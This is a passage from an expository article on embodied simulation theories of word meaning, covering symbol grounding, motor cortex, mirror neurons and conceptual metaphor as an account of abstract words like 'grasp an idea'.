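# Embodied simulation and word meaning: from grasping a cup to grasping an idea

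## How words get their meaning, and why abstract words are the hard case

Embodied simulation is a family of theories that say understanding a word involves partly re-running the experience it refers to, in the same brain systems that handle perception, action and emotion. On these theories, a person who hears "cup" re-activates, faintly and usually without noticing, some of the brain activity involved in seeing a cup or picking one up. The idea has spread through psychology, linguistics and neuroscience since 1999. Its opponents argue that concepts are held elsewhere in the brain, in a format unrelated to the senses or movement.

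Supporters and critics of embodied simulation disagree most over abstract words, because ideas can't be seen or held. Some supporters answer that metaphor connects these words to physical experience. They argue that English speakers talk of "grasping" an idea because people think of understanding in terms of using the hands, and that the brain areas that close the fingers around a cup also help with understanding. Researchers have been testing this for about two decades. The underlying question of how words come to mean anything is older than these experiments.

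### The symbol grounding problem

A dictionary explains words with more words. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) built a thought experiment on this fact, with an easier and a harder version. In the easier one, somebody tries to learn Chinese as a second language using only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each unfamiliar character leads to a string of others, and the search never reaches a meaning. Harnad thought this difficult but not hopeless. Cryptologists have deciphered ancient scripts from a similar position, because they already speak a language and can guess what people in the past were likely to write about. In the harder version, the learner has no first language, and so has no prior knowledge of this kind to use. Harnad judged this task impossible, and adding the whole of Chinese literature to the dictionary would not help.

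Grounding is the connection between a word or concept and something other than further words, such as perception, action or feeling. The symbol grounding problem is the question of where that connection comes from if the mind works by shuffling symbols. (Harnad aimed it at symbolic artificial intelligence as well, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes.)

A word doesn't need its own connection to the senses if it can be defined with words that are already grounded. In Harnad's example, someone who has learned by sight to recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "horse with stripes", and could then recognise the first zebra they see. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) extends this idea to a whole dictionary, treated as a network of words linked by definitions. Because definitions are circular, nobody can learn every word from definitions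 alone, but a learner who already knows a suitable smaller set of words can learn all the others that way. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how large that set must be and how its words differ from the rest. The 2008 paper also allows that people do not, and perhaps cannot, learn some highly abstract words, such as those of mathematics and philosophy, directly from the senses. Perhaps "justice" is grounded in the same way as "zebra", but through a longer chain of definitions. If so, abstract words can be grounded without metaphor.

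The dictionary argument also leaves open when grounding is needed. *Embodiment*, a survey chapter on the idea in linguistics, separates two easily confused claims. The developmental claim is that bodily experience shapes a concept while a person acquires it. The claim about use is that the perceptual and motor links stay active whenever the person thinks with the concept. A child might learn "cup" by handling cups and later, as an adult, understand the word without using the hand areas of the brain. That would fully satisfy Harnad's argument, so embodied simulation, which is a claim about use, needs separate evidence.

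### Concepts as symbols, and the challenge of 1999

For most of history, the usual view was that thought draws on perception. The psychologist Barsalou (1999) traces this view from Aristotle through Locke and Kant in *Perceptual symbol systems*. Bergen, in *Embodiment, simulation and meaning*, finds a neurological version in Carl Wernicke, who wrote in 1874 that the concept "bell" consists of linked memories of how bells look, feel and sound. The view fell out of favour in the twentieth century, first because of behaviourism and then because of the influence of logic and the computer. The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that people think in an inner "language of thought", and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn likewise treated thinking as computation over symbols.

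Such symbols are amodal, meaning that their format is not tied to any sense or to movement. Barsalou compares them to words. The word "chair" does not resemble a chair, and neither does an amodal symbol for one. The words "blue" and "green" are no more alike than "blue" and "red", and the same is true of amodal symbols for the colours. According to Casasanto's *Embodied Semantics* (2022), this view implied that sensory and motor areas of the brain processed the forms of words when people heard, read or pronounced them, while the meanings were stored in areas tied to no single sense, especially in the left temporal lobe.

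Barsalou conceded that abstract concepts cause this older view no special trouble, because a symbol for justice is the same sort of thing as a symbol for a cup. But he objected that nobody had explained how the brain turns a perception into an amodal symbol, or how it gets from the symbol back to the world, and that there was little direct evidence for the symbols. Fodor answered the grounding problem by saying that symbols get their meaning when the system connects to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that finding the right way is almost the whole problem of cognition.

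Three proposals in 1999 broke with the amodal view. Barsalou argued that attention picks out parts of an experience, such as the purr of a cat, that memory stores them, and that the brain later partly re-activates the sensory and motor areas that produced them. *Words in the brain's language* (Pulvermüller, 1999) started from the finding that neurons that are often active together strengthen their connections. A child who often hears or says "kick" while kicking should therefore develop a single circuit that joins the sound of the word to neurons controlling the leg. In *Philosophy in the Flesh*, the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson made the most sweeping claim. *A new look at our old (and not so old) philosophy* (Bernárdez, 2000) quotes their definition of an embodied concept as a neural structure that is part of the brain's sensorimotor system or makes use of it.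 *A Conversation with George Lakoff* (1999) gives another of the book's main points: "Abstract concepts are largely metaphorical."

### Cups, kicks and justice

The brain has plenty to re-run for words like "cup" and "kick". A cup has a typical shape, a weight, a sound when it is put down on a table and a way of fitting the hand, and kicking involves swinging the leg. "Justice" may bring to mind a judge, a fair division of a cake or the release of a wrongly convicted prisoner, but these have no look or movement in common. Casasanto argues that a person could mentally replay all the sights and sounds of a trial and still not understand what justice is.

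Pulvermüller proposed a reason for the difference. In his model, a word gains links outside the language areas when it occurs reliably, not just frequently, with a particular sight or action, because the connection between two neurons weakens when one fires without the other. "The" appears with every kind of object but only rarely with any particular kind, so it forms no lasting link to any of them. Pulvermüller expected the circuit for "philosophy" to lie mostly in the language areas, with a few clusters of neurons beyond them. He expected wide circuits for "joy" and "anger", although they are also abstract, because characteristic facial expressions, muscle contractions and bodily arousal accompany these emotions. Abstract words are therefore not all equally hard to account for, and "time" and "multiplication", which Casasanto lists among the concepts with no clear emotional charge, are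 harder cases than "anger".

The three proposals explain abstract words differently. Lakoff and Johnson relied on metaphor. Barsalou thought metaphor insufficient and added simulations of whole events, including what goes on in the mind during them. Pulvermüller attributed the most abstract vocabulary largely to the brain's language areas. Researchers who believed that the body matters to meaning therefore never all accepted the claim that grasping an idea recruits the circuits for grasping a cup, and evidence against it would leave much of their position intact.

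### Four kinds of sentence

To test that claim, experimenters compare sentences that differ in how they use an action word.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Literal action | John grasps the cup. | A hand closing on an object |
| Action metaphor | John grasps the concept. | Understanding, in a word for a hand action |
| Idiom | John kicked the bucket. | Dying, which neither "kick" nor "bucket" would suggest |
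| Abstract paraphrase | John understands the concept. | Understanding, with no action word |

The cup and concept examples come from *The role of embodied cognition in action language comprehension*. The most useful comparison for testing the metaphor claim is between the second and fourth rows, because the fourth has nearly the same meaning without a word for a hand action. A difference between them would still be ambiguous, since "grasp" might activate the hand area out of habit, whatever the sentence means. Idioms help with this because they contain an action word whose usual meaning is unrelated to the meaning of the phrase. If "kicked the bucket" engaged the foot area as strongly as a metaphor built on kicking, habit would be the likelier explanation for both.

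*Time-Course of Motor Involvement in Literal and Metaphoric Action Sentence Processing* (Reilly, Howerton and Desai, 2019) raises a related doubt about whether "hammered" is the same word in "The spike was hammered into the ground" and "The army was hammered in the battle". It could be two words that happen to sound alike, as with the bank of a river and the bank that lends money. Or it could be one word whose figurative sense still rests on the literal one, as the metaphor claim requires.

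Real sentences do not always fit the table's categories. *The Story So Far* (Galetzka, 2017), a review of the field, discusses "Pablo kicked the habit" as an idiomatic use of the verb, but in a passage about metaphor. Only "kicked" departs from its everyday sense, so the sentence falls somewhere between metaphor and idiom. Many idioms, such as "kick the bucket", can also be read literally. *Motor activation in literal and non-literal sentences* criticises an earlier study because the experimenters could not assume that their volunteers had read such phrases figuratively.

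### The body map in motor cortex

Primary motor cortex sends movement commands to the muscles. It is a strip of the brain that runs over each hemisphere from the crown of the head down towards the ear. Each part of the body has its own patch, and neighbouring parts, such as the thumb and index finger, have neighbouring patches. The foot's patch is near the top, the hand's is further down the side and the mouth's is lowest. This layout is called somatotopy. Each hemisphere controls the opposite side of the body, so the left one moves the right hand. Premotor cortex, which is just in front of primary motor cortex, prepares movements and has roughly the same map.

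Areas further back, in the parietal lobe, plan actions. They combine the sight of a cup with the felt position of the arm, so that the hand reaches the right place with the right grip. Some authors count these areas as part of the motor system, while others include only primary motor and premotor cortex. The definition affects how strongly a result supports simulation. Casasanto accepts only areas specialised for one sense or for movement as a test of simulation, because researchers on both sides already expect to find meaning in regions that combine several kinds of information. Activity in a parietal planning area is therefore weaker evidence for simulation than activity in the hand patch of primary motor cortex.

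The map lets a vague theory predict where in the brain activity should rise. "Kick" should raise activity in the foot patch more than in the others, "pick" in the hand patch and "lick" in the mouth patch. The mouth patch is the least useful test because we use the mouth to say every word, and in Pulvermüller's own model, the brain stores the sounds of words partly in nearby motor areas. Activity there may therefore reflect pronunciation rather than the meaning of "lick".

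### What the brain methods measure, and what they change

Psychologists can also study understanding by timing people's responses. In one experiment that Casasanto discusses, people judged more quickly that two words were related when the words' positions on a screen matched those of the objects, as with "branch" above "root". They might have pictured a tree, or they might have used an amodal fact, stored with the word, that branches belong at the top. Casasanto holds that the simulation and amodal theories predict the same result in most of the thousands of behavioural experiments on simulation, and that looking at where the brain is active is a better way to distinguish them.

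Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which rises where neurons have been active. It locates activity well, but blood flow peaks four or five seconds after the event, long after the reader has understood the word. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. It can follow activity by the millisecond but locates it only roughly. EEG research has shown that readers can tell within about 400 milliseconds whether a word makes sense in its sentence, so a simulation that contributes to meaning must occur sooner than that. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) detects the weak magnetic fields that the brain's electrical currents produce. It times activity precisely and locates it better than EEG does.

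All three methods observe the brain without altering it, so they can show only that motor activity accompanies understanding. Casasanto compares this to a survey in which coffee drinkers have more heart attacks. The coffee might be harmless, and stress might cause both the drinking and the heart attacks. Motor activity could likewise be a by-product of understanding. Galetzka reports the objection that a person first understands a word through amodal concepts, and that activity then spreads to the motor areas. Early motor activity makes this less likely but does not rule it out, because signals can, by Pulvermüller's estimate, travel round a loop of areas a few centimetres apart in some hundredths of a second.

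To test whether a brain area plays a causal role in understanding words, researchers have to change its activity. In transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses that briefly raise or lower activity in the small area of cortex beneath it. In transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS), a weak, steady current between electrodes on the scalp makes neurons over a wider region more or less likely to fire. If disturbing the hand area changes how people process "write" but not "wander", the hand area contributes to processing "write". In some TMS studies, researchers instead pulse the motor cortex while a volunteer reads and record the twitch in a muscle. Casasanto does not count these as tests of cause, because the twitch measures the muscle's response rather than comprehension.

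Brain damage is an older source of causal evidence. Bergen values it but notes that strokes and injuries often affect several areas, no two patients have the same damage, and patients' brains have usually had time to reorganise before researchers test them.

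## The simulation account of concrete words

The case for embodied simulation is strongest for concrete words. The account describes how people store their experience with the things these words name, and how a word later brings part of that experience back.

### From the sound "cat" to its meaning

Someone who strokes a cat sees its shape, hears it purr, feels its fur and perhaps enjoys its company. The brain first handles this experience in separate modality-specific areas, each specialised for one sense or for movement. Visual cortex processes the cat's shape, auditory cortex processes its purr, and somatosensory cortex processes the feel of its fur, while motor cortex moves the hand. Convergence zones then combine the signals from these areas, and lasting memories of cats build up there. Casasanto thinks supporters and critics of simulation can agree on all of this.

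The two accounts differ on what happens when the person later hears the word "cat". On both, auditory cortex processes the sound, and areas in the left temporal lobe recognise it as a familiar word. On the older, amodal account, the brain then finds the meaning in areas tied to no single sense, and understanding requires nothing more. On the simulation account, the word is only a cue that activates memory traces in the convergence zones. These traces partly re-activate the visual, auditory, touch and motor areas that were active when the person met real cats. Understanding the word therefore reverses the flow of information during the original experience, which ran from these modality-specific areas to the convergence zones.

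Both sides therefore put lasting memories in much the same places, but they disagree about whether activity there is enough for understanding. Barsalou borrowed the idea of a convergence zone from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who thought that a zone contains only instructions for rebuilding fragments of an experience in sensory and motor cortex, rather than knowledge of what a cat looks like. If Damasio was right, activity in a convergence zone alone would not be a thought about cats.

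Context affects which fragments a word re-activates. In Casasanto's examples, "My pet cat is a white Angora" may re-activate brain areas for touch and for moving the hand, because Angoras have very soft fur. "The black cat dashed across the road" may re-activate areas for seeing motion and speed. Casasanto leaves open whether a musician's remark that the band's drummer is "a cool cat" would activate anything to do with furry animals. The situation and the listener's history with the word also matter.

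### Barsalou's simulators

Barsalou wrote his 1999 paper mainly to show that a theory of concepts based on perception could offer more than recordings, contrary to what many critics assumed. A photograph of a picnic, for example, records the light from every part of the scene but does not sort the scene into trees, a table and a watermelon. He proposed the simulator, an organised body of memories about one kind of thing, together with the ability to produce new simulations from them.

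He described how a person might acquire a simulator for cars. Looking at a first car, the person attends to the doors, wheels and windows, and stores each in memory with its place in the car's overall shape. A second car brings the first to mind, so the person attends to some of the same parts and stores the new doors in the same place as the old ones. Links between the parts of one car help the person recall that car as a whole. The stored doors of different cars inhibit each other, which helps to keep the memories of the two cars distinct. After many cars, the simulator contains far more than any one thought could use, including the roar of the engine and the feel of the pedal, and each simulation draws on a small part of it.

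For Barsalou, the simulator is the concept, and each simulation is one way of thinking about the thing. People can therefore think of birds differently from one day to the next and still have a single, stable concept of a bird. Simulators also perform the functions that theorists had assigned to amodal symbols. A person recognises an object as a chair if their chair simulator can produce a good enough match for it. Someone who wants to hide from a new arrival in a restaurant can simulate using a newspaper or a matchbook and work out that only the newspaper would cover their face. Simulators can also combine. The one for "above" keeps only two regions of space, one over the other, so a person can put a balloon in the upper region and a cloud in the lower one, or replace the cloud with a jet to the left of a cloud. Sentences guide these combinations, which lets people understand descriptions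 of things they have never seen.

Barsalou argued that if perceptual memories can do all this, amodal symbols are redundant. If an amodal symbol for "dog" gets its meaning from stored memories of dogs, the brain could use those memories without the symbol. The argument succeeds only if simulators can do everything the symbols do, and Barsalou did not fully specify how simulators work. In his theory, recognising a chair depends on how well a simulation fits it, but he did not explain how the brain measures fit, and thought that rival theories had not explained this either. He also described simulators by what they do and left it to later work to find the neurons responsible.

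### Simulation without mental pictures

Barsalou defined simulation as neural activity that may or may not come with conscious experience, so it doesn't require a picture in the mind's eye. Some people have little or no mental imagery, and he saw no reason why their concepts should be any less perceptual. Conscious images may also be too specific to serve as concepts. It is hard to picture a triangle without giving it a particular orientation, but the concept covers all triangles. Neurons that respond to lines of any length and to corners of any angle could together represent every triangle.

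Casasanto adds that people listening to ordinary speech usually form no conscious image of what they hear about. They also don't make a petting motion when they hear "I pet the cat", and nobody knows why. The motor cortex may never complete the command to move, or the brain may complete it and then block it.

This distinction answers the objection that people often understand words without picturing anything. It also means that people can't tell by introspection whether they are simulating, and that experiments on deliberate imagery do not by themselves show what happens during ordinary understanding.

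### Circuits that join a word to its meaning

Pulvermüller's rule that neurons strengthen their links when they fire together is the kind of mechanism Barsalou left out. *Neurobiological mechanisms for language, symbols and concepts* (Pulvermüller, 2023) reviews computer models used to test what this rule produces in a network with some of the structure of the human brain.

One model represented six brain areas, three in the temporal lobe that process sound and three in the frontal lobe that include the mouth's part of motor cortex. To copy a babbling baby, who hears each syllable while saying it, the modellers activated one set of neurons in the motor area and another in the auditory area at the same time. At first only these neurons responded reliably. But they sometimes activated others by chance, which strengthened the links between them, and with repetition a chain of linked neurons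 grew inwards from each end until the two chains met. Each syllable or word ended up with its own set of tightly linked neurons across all six areas, which could become active as a whole.

A larger model, with twelve areas, included word meaning. The modellers activated neurons for a word's sound and pronunciation together with neurons in visual cortex if the word named an object, or in the hand area of motor cortex if it named an action. In both cases, the circuits for the word and for what it refers to merged into one. The merged circuits extended into visual areas for object words and motor areas for action words, but most of their neurons were in the hubs that connect the other areas.

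The models show that a simple, biologically realistic learning rule can link words to sights and movements. They are weaker evidence about how people understand words, because the modellers decided which patterns to pair. Since most of each circuit lies in the hubs, the neurons in visual and motor cortex might contribute much or little to meaning. Pulvermüller himself said that whether these neurons are necessary is still controversial.

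Association alone also doesn't explain how the brain selects the features relevant to a word. A child who hears "dog" may be looking at a lead and a lamp post as well as a dog. Pulvermüller argued in *Grounding meaning in actions and perceptions* that the brain needs a way to link the relevant features and separate them from the rest. He proposed that neurons near the sensory and motor areas act as logical switches. One might fire only when two features occur together, and another when exactly one of them does.

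### The concept of grasping

*The Brain's Concepts* (Gallese and Lakoff, 2005) gives the most detailed simulation account of a single word, "grasp." Lakoff and Vittorio Gallese, a neuroscientist in Parma who helped discover mirror neurons, tried to place the whole concept within the brain's systems for perception and action.

Gallese and Lakoff began with evidence that imagining something uses some of the same brain areas as doing it. When people picture a scene, parts of their visual cortex become active, and when they imagine exercise, their heart rate rises with the imagined effort. Gallese and Lakoff then hypothesized that understanding uses the same areas as imagining, writing that "understanding is imagination". On this view, someone who couldn't imagine picking up a glass, or seeing another person do it, couldn't understand the sentence "Harry picked up the glass". They treated imagination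 as a form of simulation, and deliberate imagery as the voluntary kind. But their evidence came largely from people imagining things on purpose, so it supports the link between imagining and doing without establishing that understanding works the same way.

Gallese and Lakoff drew the details of grasping from recordings of single neurons in macaque monkeys. Some neurons in premotor cortex fire when the monkey turns its head towards a nearby spot, and also when an object appears or makes a sound there. Others, called canonical neurons, fire when the monkey grasps an object and when it merely sees one it could grasp. Seeing a small object activates the neurons for gripping with finger and thumb. Mirror neurons fire when the monkey performs an action and when it watches another individual do something similar. About 30% of mirror neurons fire only when the two actions match exactly. The rest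 are less specific, and may fire both when the monkey uses a pincer grip itself and when it sees any kind of grasp. Gallese and Lakoff interpreted all three patterns as simulation, in which the brain runs through an action without carrying it out.

Still other neurons fire only while the monkey acts. Some fire during any grasp, by hand or mouth, some during only one type of grip, and some only while the hand is opening or closing. When a monkey closes its finger and thumb on a nut, all three kinds of neuron are active. Gallese and Lakoff suggested that in simulation the first kind could fire without the other two, which would let a person think of grasping without any particular grip in mind.

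They described the concept itself as a schema, a network of neurons with adjustable settings that they called parameters. A cat has a simple example of a parameter. The firing rate of one group of its neurons determines whether it struts, trots or gallops, and the detailed leg movements follow automatically. Gallese and Lakoff thought that language can express such settings but nothing beneath them, so that people can talk about force and direction but not about the neural activity that produces them. Their schema for "grasp" has these parts:

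| Part of the schema | Content |
|---|---|
| Roles | An agent, an object, the object's location and the action |
| Initial condition | The object is within reach |
| Starting phase | The hand opens and moves towards the object |
| Central phase | The hand closes, with a force that suits the object's weight and fragility |
| Purpose and manner | The hand encloses the object, in a grip that suits it |
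| Final state | The agent controls the object |

The schema allows for variation. Someone who finds that a ball is made of slippery iron will grasp it as well as they can, and may leave out or change some parts of the schema. Gallese and Lakoff thought the same network could guide a real grasp, recognise someone else's and support understanding of the word.

### The duplication argument

Gallese and Lakoff's main argument against amodal concepts starts from this table. Any account of "grasp" has to include the agent, the object, the phases, the purpose and the manner. Neuroscientists have found all of this structure in the sensory-motor system. If the concept were somewhere else, the brain would need a second copy of the structure, and another for every other action concept. It would also need to connect each copy to the right parts of the motor system so that people could apply the concept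 to real grasps. Gallese and Lakoff concluded that the copy is unnecessary by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations.

A critic can begin by denying that the concept has parts. Gallese and Lakoff acknowledged in a footnote that the claim that it does is controversial, and pointed to Fodor for the alternative. If "grasp" is a single symbol connected to grasping in the world, it has no parts to duplicate. This leaves much of the problem unsolved, because people also know that grasping involves an agent and an object, and the brain must store that knowledge somewhere.

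A stronger objection is that the two structures may differ. The motor system has to set the force of the grip, but a reader can understand "Harry picked up the glass" without knowing how hard Harry squeezed. The reader does need to know that it was Harry, whereas mirror neurons, by Gallese and Lakoff's own account, don't specify who is acting. Gallese and Lakoff also reported that these neurons don't fire when the monkey sees someone use pliers, although people speak of grasping things with pliers. If the concept leaves out most of the motor detail and adds other information, storing it separately would not simply duplicate the motor structure.

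The critic can also accept some duplication. Occam's razor is a guide to choosing between theories, and a brain might well store similar information in two places if the information serves two purposes. Even the simulation account posits memory traces in convergence zones as well as activity in sensory and motor areas. Gallese and Lakoff had already argued that the brain may have no areas dedicated to linking the senses, because premotor neurons combine sight, touch and sound. But the more their grasping network resembles a convergence zone, the harder their position is to tell apart from its rivals, because an opponent of simulation can more easily accept that the concept is there.

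They also argued more directly that understanding a concrete concept requires simulation, that the sensory-motor system carries out the simulation, and that understanding such a concept therefore requires the sensory-motor system. The conclusion follows, but the first premise is the hypothesis in dispute.

Gallese and Lakoff did not expect a small brain injury to remove the concept of grasping, because the network behind it extends over several lobes. A patient who could no longer grasp but still understood the word would count against their account only if the damage had also destroyed the ability to recognise and imagine grasping. They put more weight on brain imaging as a test, and expected activity to follow the body map when people understood sentences about biting, holding and kicking.

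### The dispute over mirror neurons

Gallese and Lakoff relied heavily on evidence from monkeys, which they justified by the similarity between the relevant areas of monkey and human brains. Gregory Hickok, in *Eight Problems for the Mirror Neuron Theory of Action Understanding*, questioned what the monkey recordings show. He was criticising the theory that mirror neurons allow an animal to understand the actions it sees. The neuroscientist Giacomo Rizzolatti and colleagues, including Gallese, had developed this theory.

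Hickok first objected that nobody had tested this theory directly. When researchers disabled part of the premotor area that contains mirror neurons, monkeys had trouble grasping, but no study had reported that they also had trouble understanding others' grasps. Rizzolatti and Laila Craighero had argued that such a test was not feasible because the mirror system covers both hemispheres and parts of the parietal lobe, other mechanisms can also recognise actions, and destroying the whole system would cause more general problems. Hickok answered that if a monkey could no longer grasp but understood grasping, that would still be evidence against the theory.

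Supporters had no direct test, so they cited two experiments in which monkeys had incomplete information about an action. Neither measured whether the monkeys understood anything. In one, a screen hid the final part of a grasp, and more than half of the mirror neurons tested still fired. In the other, some fired when the monkey only heard a peanut being cracked or paper being torn. Gallese and Lakoff explained both results by simulation. Hickok proposed simpler explanations, that the monkey could remember the object behind the screen and that it could have learned to associate the sound with the action. Only about 15% of mirror neurons responded to the sounds, so if a neuron must respond to sound alone to count as encoding meaning, the other 85% do not qualify.

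Hickok also compared mirror neurons with canonical neurons. Most specialists think canonical neurons help prepare the hand when a monkey sees an object but play no part in identifying the object. Hickok saw no good reason to treat mirror neurons differently. The comparison is especially awkward for Gallese and Lakoff, who had used canonical neurons as evidence about concepts.

Gallese, Gernsbacher, Hickok and colleagues debated these points in writing in *Mirror Neuron Forum* (2011). Gallese replied that neurons in this part of premotor cortex respond to the goal of grasping, whatever movements achieve it, so they represent more than the motion of the fingers. He added that, in groups of patients, those who have difficulty performing actions also tend to have difficulty recognising them. The neuroscientist Marco Iacoboni cited patients with frontal damage who struggled to put pictures of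 human actions in order, but not pictures of physical events such as a falling object. Hickok proposed that mirror neurons help an animal choose its response to what it sees. On that theory, there should also be "antimirror" neurons, which link one action to a different one, such as an attack to running away.

The patient evidence is more relevant to human understanding than the recordings from monkeys, but it concerns actions that people see, not words. Gallese conceded that people can understand an action without mirror neurons, since they understand that a dog is barking without any activity in their own motor system. Iacoboni conceded that his mother, who doesn't play tennis, has some understanding of what Roger Federer is doing when he hits a backhand volley. But both argued that mirror neurons provide a richer understanding "from within", which lets an experienced player predict where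 the ball will go. The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher replied that published experiments already contradicted even this narrower claim.

The concession weakens the case for a special role for the motor system more than it weakens simulation in general. A person could still understand "bark" by simulating the sight and sound of a dog. Pulvermüller's account of action words also doesn't need mirror neurons, because it relies on learned association, as does Hickok's explanation of the monkey experiments. Pulvermüller and Hickok disagree about whether the motor activity associated with a word is part of its meaning or merely follows from it.

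### Strong and weak embodiment

These theories also differ in how large a role they give simulation. According to strong embodiment, simulation is necessary for meaning, while according to weak embodiment it contributes when the context calls for it. Gallese and Lakoff took the strong view of concrete words, and Barsalou leaned toward it, because his theory has no amodal symbols to represent meaning if simulation fails. Casasanto describes a moderate version, in which simulation makes up only part of a word's meaning. *How neurons make meaning* (2013) gives a role both to sensory and motor areas and to "disembodied" mechanisms in areas that combine the senses.

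The effect of context is compatible with both views. If "cat" sometimes brings back the feel of fur and sometimes the sight of a cat running fast, neither can always be necessary for understanding the word. But a supporter of strong embodiment can reply that some simulation is always necessary, even though its content varies.

Disrupting the brain could distinguish strong from weak embodiment more clearly. If someone temporarily lost the use of all the areas that simulate grasping, strong embodiment implies that they would no longer properly understand the word "grasp". Weak embodiment implies that they might follow most conversations normally but become slower or less accurate when the details of the action mattered, such as when judging whether a person could grasp a melon with one hand. Weak embodiment is easier to defend, partly because its supporters can blame any negative result on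 the wrong context. To test it fairly, they have to say beforehand which tasks should depend on simulation and which should not.

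## How metaphor is supposed to carry grounding to abstract ideas

Lakoff and Johnson's *Metaphors We Live By* (1980) set out conceptual metaphor theory, which holds that people think about abstract things using what they know about physical ones. On this account, abstract words such as "love" and "recession" are grounded indirectly, through that knowledge.

### Love as a journey

English speakers say that a relationship has hit a dead end, that a marriage is on the rocks or that a couple have come to a crossroads, and few notice anything poetic in these phrases. Lakoff (1993), in *The Contemporary Theory of Metaphor*, argued that they all express a single lasting mental link between love and journeys. For Lakoff, the metaphor is this link, a mapping or set of correspondences between a source domain, which the metaphor draws on (journeys), and a target domain, which it is about (love).

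| Source domain: a journey | Target domain: love |
|---|---|
| Travellers | Lovers |
| Their vehicle | The relationship |
| The destination they share | The life goals they share |
| Obstacles on the way | Difficulties in the relationship |

The mapping also carries over conclusions. Suppose one partner in a couple says "We're stuck." Travellers in a stuck car can get it moving again, stay in it and give up on arriving, or get out and leave it behind. Staying takes the least effort but won't get them where they wanted to go. Replacing each item with its counterpart in the table gives a set of conclusions about love. The couple can try to repair the relationship, stay in it and give up on their goals, or separate, and staying is the easiest choice but leaves them unsatisfied. On Lakoff's account, people don't have to learn these conclusions about love separately, because they already know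 the corresponding ones about cars.

Lakoff also pointed to expressions that people understand the first time they hear them, such as the song lyric "We're driving in the fast lane on the freeway of love." Neither "freeway" nor "fast lane" has an established romantic meaning. Listeners still take the line to be about an exciting affair that might end in somebody getting hurt, because they know that driving fast is exciting and dangerous. They couldn't interpret it this way if they had only memorised a romantic meaning for each travel word.

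Lakoff described the mapping as a fixed pattern that may or may not apply to a given word. He did not think it runs automatically whenever someone mentions love. The theory therefore allows people to use a metaphorical word without thinking about the source domain, which makes it more plausible but harder to test.

### Grasping, seeing, following and digesting

According to Gallese and Lakoff, love has more than a dozen metaphors of this kind, and understanding has several. In *Mapping the brain's metaphor circuitry* (2014), Lakoff credits the linguists Eve Sweetser and Alan Schwartz with noticing that English treats the mind as a body and describes thought in terms of four things that bodies do.

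| Bodily activity | An idea is | Understanding is | Communicating is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | A location | Following | Leading | "Do you follow me?" |
| Seeing | A thing seen | Seeing | Showing | "I see what you mean." |
| Handling objects | An object | Grasping | Sending | "Turn it over in your mind." |
| Eating | Food | Digesting | Feeding | "That's a half-baked idea." |

In The Philosophers' Magazine, Johnson worked through the metaphor of understanding as seeing. Light corresponds to whatever lets us understand an idea, and something that blocks the view corresponds to whatever prevents us from doing so. People can therefore ask for more light on a subject or call an argument illuminating.

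The grasp schema from Gallese and Lakoff's account of the literal word suggests a similar list of correspondences for grasping. The person grasping would correspond to the thinker, and the object to the idea. Being able to reach the object would correspond to being able to understand the idea, and controlling the object would correspond to being able to use the idea. This would explain why we can say that an idea is beyond someone's reach, or that a student with a weak grasp of algebra is likely to lose it under pressure.

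### How a child might come to link warmth with affection

Lakoff and Johnson later concluded that "love is a journey" combines simpler metaphors: purposes are destinations, intimacy is physical closeness, and a relationship is a container that people can enter and leave. They used the term "primary metaphors" for those that can't be broken down further, and thought that children acquire hundreds of them, mostly before they can talk.

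In *Explaining Embodied Cognition Results*, Lakoff (2012) explained how this could happen without teaching. When parents hold a child affectionately, the child feels their affection and the warmth of their bodies at the same time. Other experiences occur together just as regularly. The level in a glass rises as someone pours in more water, which links quantity with height. A baby who wants a toy has to crawl to it, which links purposes with destinations. Because children everywhere have such experiences, Lakoff expected many primary metaphors to be common across cultures.

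The proposed mechanism starts with the same learning rule as Pulvermüller's word circuits. The neurons for warmth and for affection are regularly active together, so a circuit forms that joins them. But this link would work equally well in both directions, and the metaphor does not, since we call a friendly person warm but don't call a warm object affectionate.

To explain the difference, Lakoff drew on unpublished work by the computer scientist Srini Narayanan and on a property of neurons called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If one neuron regularly fires just before another, the connection from the first to the second grows stronger and any connection in the opposite direction grows weaker. Lakoff argued that the brain monitors temperature all the time but affection only some of the time, so activity flows more regularly from temperature to affection, and temperature becomes the source.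 He gave the same explanation for height and quantity. But neurons that are always active will fire just after their neighbours about as often as just before them, so constant activity alone does not show that temperature would come first.

A mapping also requires more than a learned association. People learn to associate lightning with thunder because they often see one shortly before they hear the other, but they don't reason about thunder as if it were a kind of light. In *The Neural Theory of Metaphor*, Lakoff proposed a more elaborate circuit for mappings. It has a separate one-way link for each correspondence, such as one from travellers to lovers and one from vehicle to relationship, and a group of neurons that switches all the links on or off together. The switch lets a person think about a car journey without thinking about love. Lakoff inferred these circuits from what the brain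 would need to do to process metaphors, so they are hypotheses rather than observed circuits.

Complex metaphors combine several primary ones. Lakoff gave the example of the "glass ceiling" in a lecture described in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Brains Think*. In this metaphor, success is height, and the ceiling is an obstacle to rising. Knowing is seeing, so a person below the glass knows about the goal they are not allowed to reach.

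### Narayanan's model: from walking to economics

Narayanan's computer model, KARMA, was an attempt to show that the machinery for controlling movement can also reason about abstract subjects. He built it for his 1997 doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, and Gallese and Lakoff relied on it in their 2005 paper. Its basic unit is the executing schema, or X-schema, a step-by-step model of an action. Gallese and Lakoff listed seven phases, which apply to walking to a door roughly as follows:

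1. Initial state: the person is standing still.
2. Starting phase: they get ready to walk.
3. State before the central phase: they are ready to step.
4. Central phase: they take a step.
5. State after the central phase: they check whether they have reached the door, and then take another step, stop, or resume after an interruption.
6. Ending phase: they come to a halt.
7. Final state: they are standing at the door.

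*Srinivas Sankara Narayanan* (2011), a critical reading of the dissertation, describes the walking schema in more detail. Before each step, the simulated walker checks whether it can see. If it can't, it checks its footing, and if the footing is bad, it changes position. The program tracks quantities such as the walker's energy and the distance covered, and calculates their values at each moment from those at the moment before. Narayanan wrote the rules for these calculations by hand.

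He represented economic policy differently, as a network of facts in which the probability of each depends on the others. Metaphor maps connected the two parts. One map linked the walker to whoever was acting in the economy, and another linked taking a step to implementing a policy.

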